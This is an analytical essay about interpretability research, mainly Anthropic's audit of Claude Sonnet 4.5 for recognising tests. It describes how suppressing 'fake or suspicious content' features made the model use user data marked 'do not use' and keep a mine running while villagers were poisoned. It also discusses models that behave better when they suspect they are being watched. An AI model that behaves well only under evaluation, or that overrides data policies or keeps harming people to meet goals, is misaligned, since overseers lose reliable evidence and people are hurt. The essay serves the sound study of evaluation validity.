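Marks has worked on the case of gender and profession, and thinks much of interpretability's value lies in problems of this kind, where no data isolate what researchers want to control. Researchers pick out latents that seem to be about gender and remove them. The simpler method of deleting gendered words from the text later did well on the same task, which makes the success less impressive. This made Marks less confident that removing latents will work on harder problems, though he still argues that interpretability could in principle solve problems of this kind. Another commenter doubted that researchers would often fail to collect the missing data if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

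### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic used features in a way that depends on their labels. During training, the model had become better at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger, and that they were active on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. The model might therefore behave worse in real use than in such tests.

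Anthropic's researchers suppressed these representations and ran the tests again. *Tim Hua's Shortform* says they steered with latents and also with directions built from contrasting statements, such as one calling a scenario fiction and another calling it real. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests, says that the settings in which the model less often mentioned being tested also had higher rates of concerning behaviour. Those rates did not exceed the rates of two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, in any of the experiments.

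The report gives two examples for the "fake or suspicious content" feature. In one, the model had to train a content filter under competitive pressure and had access to real user data marked "do not use". Normally it did not use the data. With the feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that this violated the stated policy. In the other, the model managed mines whose runoff was poisoning villages. Normally it said the scenario appeared to be a test and refused to continue. With the feature suppressed, it kept production going after a clinic reported 47 patients with acute poisoning.

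These results show that suppressing the feature can make the model behave worse. What they imply about real use depends on what the feature represents:

| What the feature represents | Why suppressing it increases misbehaviour | What follows for real use |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of a test | The model takes the scenario for real | Ordinary tests make the model look too safe |
| Suspicion of anything dubious, including real scams | The model becomes less wary | Little, because the model would keep its suspicion in real use |
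| A mixture that includes the model's own caution | The edit weakens the caution directly | Little, because real use wouldn't weaken it |

The same measured rate of misbehaviour can support different estimates of how often a model would misbehave if it believed the test scenarios were real. Suppose misbehaviour rises from 1% to 9% when researchers suppress the feature. If the whole increase comes from the model no longer recognising the test, the estimate is 9%. If 6 of the 8 points come from weakened caution, the estimate falls to 3%. If the whole increase comes from reduced recognition, but the edit removed only half of that recognition and its effect is proportional, the estimate rises to 17%.

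The two published examples don't settle whether the feature represents recognition of a test or something broader, such as suspicion or caution. The mining transcript supports recognition of a test, since the model said it suspected one. In the excerpt about user data, the unsteered model gave other reasons for leaving the data out, including the warning, the lack of consent and the legal risk. It may have recognised a test without mentioning it, but the only reason to think so is the feature's label. Comparing the feature with random directions wouldn't separate these possibilities, because suspicion and caution are specific concepts too. A better experiment would give the model real phishing emails in the course of ordinary work. A feature for general suspicion should be active on them, and suppressing it should make the model worse at spotting fraud.

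The directions built from fiction and reality add some evidence because they came from a different procedure and are less likely to share all of the latents' faults. If the two agreed, the result would be less likely to be an accident of the autoencoder, although both could still represent a general sense that something is unreal.

Anthropic also checked whether the features' activity predicted the model's behavior when nobody edited the features. Its researchers took ten responses to each of 100 artificial prompts that tempted the model to misbehave. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one said it was being tested in too many of its responses. The features' activity modestly predicted whether the model would say this. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, it weakly predicted whether the model behaved well. Both predictions were weaker when the researchers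 measured the features on the prompts alone, so that the model's own remarks couldn't activate them.

Anthropic concludes that the features explain a small but real part of the variation. That is some evidence that the model normally uses them, but the features' weak predictive power doesn't show that recognising a test has only a small effect on behaviour. All 100 prompts were tests, so if the model partly recognised each one as a test, this could have improved its behaviour throughout while explaining little of the variation between responses.

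Even a correct label wouldn't reveal the model's motive. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, with no plan to deceive. Tests would still overstate its good behaviour, because real situations wouldn't provide the reminder. The motive affects what a developer should do next, since a deceptive plan would mean looking for hidden goals, while a missing reminder could be addressed by trying to train the model to remember its principles in ordinary work. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the good behaviour depends on the model recognising the test or on saying that it has. The report also leaves that last question open.

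Anthropic's main recommendation, to build more realistic tests, is sound on any of these readings. Developers would need much more evidence to use the steered misbehaviour rate as an estimate for real use. Hua has trained models that act differently in evaluations, and researchers can use such a model to check the method. They know how it behaves outside tests, so they can suppress its "being tested" feature during a test and see whether it behaves the same way.

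Anthropic reports that the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. A probe for that distinction could work very well and still poorly predict how much the model's behaviour will change after release.
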